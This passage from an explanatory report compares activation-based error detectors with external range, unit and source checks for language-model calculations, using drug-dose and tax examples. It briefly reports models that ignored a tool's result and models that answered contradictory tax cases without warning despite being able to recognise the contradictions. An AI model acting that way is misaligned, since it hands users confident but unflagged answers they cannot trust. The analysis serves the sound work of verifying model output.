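In the second fault, the patient's record gives the weight as 160 lb, but the model reads it as 160 kg. It multiplies 0.15 by 160 and gets 24 mg, or 6 mL. The correct dose for 160 lb (72.6 kg) is 10.9 mg. Neither a calculator nor a detector of calculation errors would catch this fault, because the multiplication is correct.

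In the third fault, the model calculates 10.875 mg correctly but assumes that the vial contains 2 mg per mL. It divides by 2, again with correct arithmetic, and gets 5.44 mL. That volume from the real vial contains about 21.8 mg, twice the intended dose.

| Check | Slip in the product | Pounds read as kilograms | Wrong concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error detector | May catch | Misses | Misses |
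| Recalculation from the same inputs | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Range check, 0.10–0.20 mg per kg | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Range check, maximum 20 mg | Misses | Catches | Misses |
| Unit check | Misses | Catches if the record says "lb" | Misses |
| Source check | Misses | Catches | Catches |

Hospital staff have also made the second mistake. *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights* (Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger, 2016) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a physician entered a patient's weight of 160 lb as 160 kg. The pharmacy used that weight to prepare alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and the nurses verified the dose using the same wrong weight. The patient received about 15.6 mg too much, then haemorrhaged and needed a breathing tube and a chest tube.

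Bailey and colleagues analysed 1,291 weight-related reports from 2008 to 2015. In 300 of them, staff had confused pounds and kilograms. Most errors across all the reports reached the patient, but only 11 caused harm.

*Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* found that wrong concentrations were the largest category of reported incidents with potassium, at 149 of 440, although none of those 149 had serious consequences. People made these errors, so the figures indicate which faults a hospital's checks must handle but not how often a language model would cause them.

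### What range, unit and source checks add

A range check compares a number with fixed limits. The limit per kilogram misses the pounds error because it uses the same wrong weight, and 24 mg divided by 160 kg is 0.15 mg per kg, exactly as ordered. The 20 mg maximum catches the error only because this patient is heavy enough. If the model read another patient's weight of 110 lb as 110 kg, it would order 16.5 mg instead of 7.5 mg, and the dose would pass both range checks.

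The alteplase case shows the same limitation. The correct total was 65.4 mg, or 0.9 mg per kg. At that rate, a weight of 160 kg would have required 144 mg, but the pharmacy prepared 90 mg. A maximum dose probably reduced the overdose, but it also kept the total within the limit, so the total gave nobody a reason to question it.

Checking the weight itself helps only if the number is implausible. In a draft position statement, the US Emergency Nurses Association (ENA, 2025) warns that many systems raise no alert when a weight in pounds is also plausible in kilograms. People can also override alerts. In another of the Pennsylvania reports, a pharmacist typed a patient's weight into the dose field, which raised a heparin infusion from 12 to 72 units per kg per hour, and then overrode the warning. When the pump gave a second alert, the nurse programmed it manually.

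A unit check keeps each number with its unit. It would convert 160 lb to 72.6 kg before multiplying, or reject a calculation that combines pounds with milligrams per kilogram. This prevents the model's misreading, but not the physician's error in the alteplase case, because that record already listed the weight as 160 kg. It also can't detect a wrong concentration, since 2 mg per mL and 4 mg per mL have the same units.

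A source check goes back to where a number came from. For the dose, this means weighing the patient and scanning the vial. For a financial ratio, it means confirming the company, the period and the line in the accounts. The check has to use an independent source, and the nurses' check of the alteplase dose failed because it did not.

Checking the inputs against each other can also expose a fault. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added contradictions to tax cases, such as a married couple filing both jointly and separately. Four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, calculated the tax to within 10% in about 90% or more of the original cases. When asked for the tax in the contradictory cases, they gave roughly the original answer 63–76% of the time, without any warning.

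When Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only to check the facts, the models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions. Across all six models in the study, withholding the answer whenever this check flagged a contradiction lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. The check takes one extra call to the model and needs no access to activations, but it relies on a language model's judgement, so its result is not guaranteed to be correct.

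### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

Professional advice on drug doses focuses on the inputs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US non-profit, advises hospitals to weigh patients rather than rely on an estimated or earlier weight, use only metric units, and disable the pounds setting on scales, according to a NursingCenter summary (2024). The 2026–2027 edition of ISMP's best practices adds one on scanning the codes on patients' wristbands and on products (ECRI, *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*). Scanning a product is a source check that could catch a wrong concentration.

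ECRI's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* presents these practices as recommendations, not legal requirements. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2018) also issued formal recommendations on accurate weights to the state's acute care facilities. Hospitals don't always follow such advice. ECRI's *Take Action on the Top Five Themes Identified During ISMP Consultations* describes weighing patients in pounds as a common practice in the US.

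Pharmacies outside hospitals have similar guidance. The American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* lists a new practice for 2025–2026, in which pharmacists obtain the patient's weight in metric units and use it to verify any dose based on weight. This goes further than checking the multiplication on the prescription, because the pharmacist obtains one of the inputs again.

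The IRS table rule is mandatory, so an answer that differs from the table by $3 is wrong. Bock and colleagues note that the IRS has no tax calculation program, so each software company must turn the written rules into code. A company that uses its program to check a model's returns therefore depends on its own reading of the rules.

XBRL US, a standards body, publishes open rules that programs can run to check company filings. The rules flag, for example, a cost reported as negative or a total that doesn't equal the sum of its parts. They can reveal inconsistencies without access to the company's internal records, but they can't detect a wrong figure that is consistent with the rest of the filing.

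### Where each kind of check works better

The table compares a detector that reads a model's activations with a program that recomputes or checks its numbers.

| | Internal detection | External verification |
|---|---|---|
| Faults it catches | Some calculation errors, mainly in additions by small models | Any calculation error in an expression it recomputes; some set-up errors if it also checks ranges, units and sources |
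| Time of warning | During the forward pass that writes the digit, or just after the step | Once the expression or the number exists |
| Strength of guarantee | None; it gives a probability or a score | The result is exact for the stated expression and inputs |
| False alarms | Can outnumber correct alarms when the model rarely errs | Few for exact sums; some from rounding rules or wrong reference values |
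| Cost | Little computation for a simple probe, but each new model needs labelled errors and retraining | Little computation for a sum; people have to write and update the rules |
| Access needed | The model's activations | The text, plus the original records for a source check |
| Estimates with no exact expression | Can still give a warning score, though researchers have tested this little | Can check only the range, units and sources |

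The case for internal detection is strongest when the calculation isn't written down. A model summarising a patient's notes might mention that the patient has lost "about 6%" of their body weight. To check this, an external program has to recognise the claim and work out which two weights it refers to. An internal detector that runs on every token doesn't need to find the claim first, but it raises more false alarms.

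Internal checks may also help with estimates. A program can't check a forecast of next year's sales by recomputing it, because there is no single correct formula, but a probe might read how uncertain the model is from its activations. High uncertainty would be a reason to treat the forecast with caution. The probe could not show whether the forecast is wrong, since a model can be confident and mistaken.

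A detector might also catch cases where a model ignores a tool's result, as the models that Xu and colleagues tested sometimes did. It would be most useful when the model rephrases the result, for example by giving 10.875 as "just under 11 mg", because a simple comparison could not match that phrase to the tool's output.

The most valuable internal detector would find set-up errors, because a calculator can't. Sadowski and Chudziak's models could recognise many of the contradictions that they ignored while calculating, so the conflict may be readable from their activations during the calculation. Their paper also cites Ren and colleagues, who used a model's hidden layers to detect questions that a database can't answer. But neither study tested whether a probe can detect a misread weight or a wrong concentration, and researchers trained the existing arithmetic detectors on wrong digits.

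External verification is strongest when the inputs are in structured records and the rules are public. Beskorovainyi's program, which uses no language model, processed 680 filing cases in 1.4 seconds and got 95.3% right in the final test. In TaxLab, 3,142 rules each link one field of a tax form to an official source, so an accountant can trace a wrong figure to the rule behind it, which an activation score does not allow.

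A program that recalculates a dose would catch a nurse's mistake just as well as a model's, but an activation monitor can't detect the nurse's. In *Medical error reporting software program development and its impact*, a study of paediatric units, staff attributed 32 of 72 reported errors to wrong calculations of doses or infusion rates.

An external check that tests only the final answer can pass a faulty program. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program that should have allowed $2,000 for the taxpayer, Alice, and $2,000 for her dependent father, Bob. It counted Bob twice and Alice not at all, so the total was still $4,000 and the answer passed. If somebody corrected only the double count, the allowance would fall to $2,000 and the tax would be wrong. Checking each person's allowance separately would expose both mistakes.

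False alarms are expensive when a person has to handle them. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) assigns a cost of $270 to each case a tax system declines, based on the IRS's figure for the average cost of filing a return. If an internal detector sent 10% of correct returns to an accountant at that price, it would add $27 to the average cost of a correct return.
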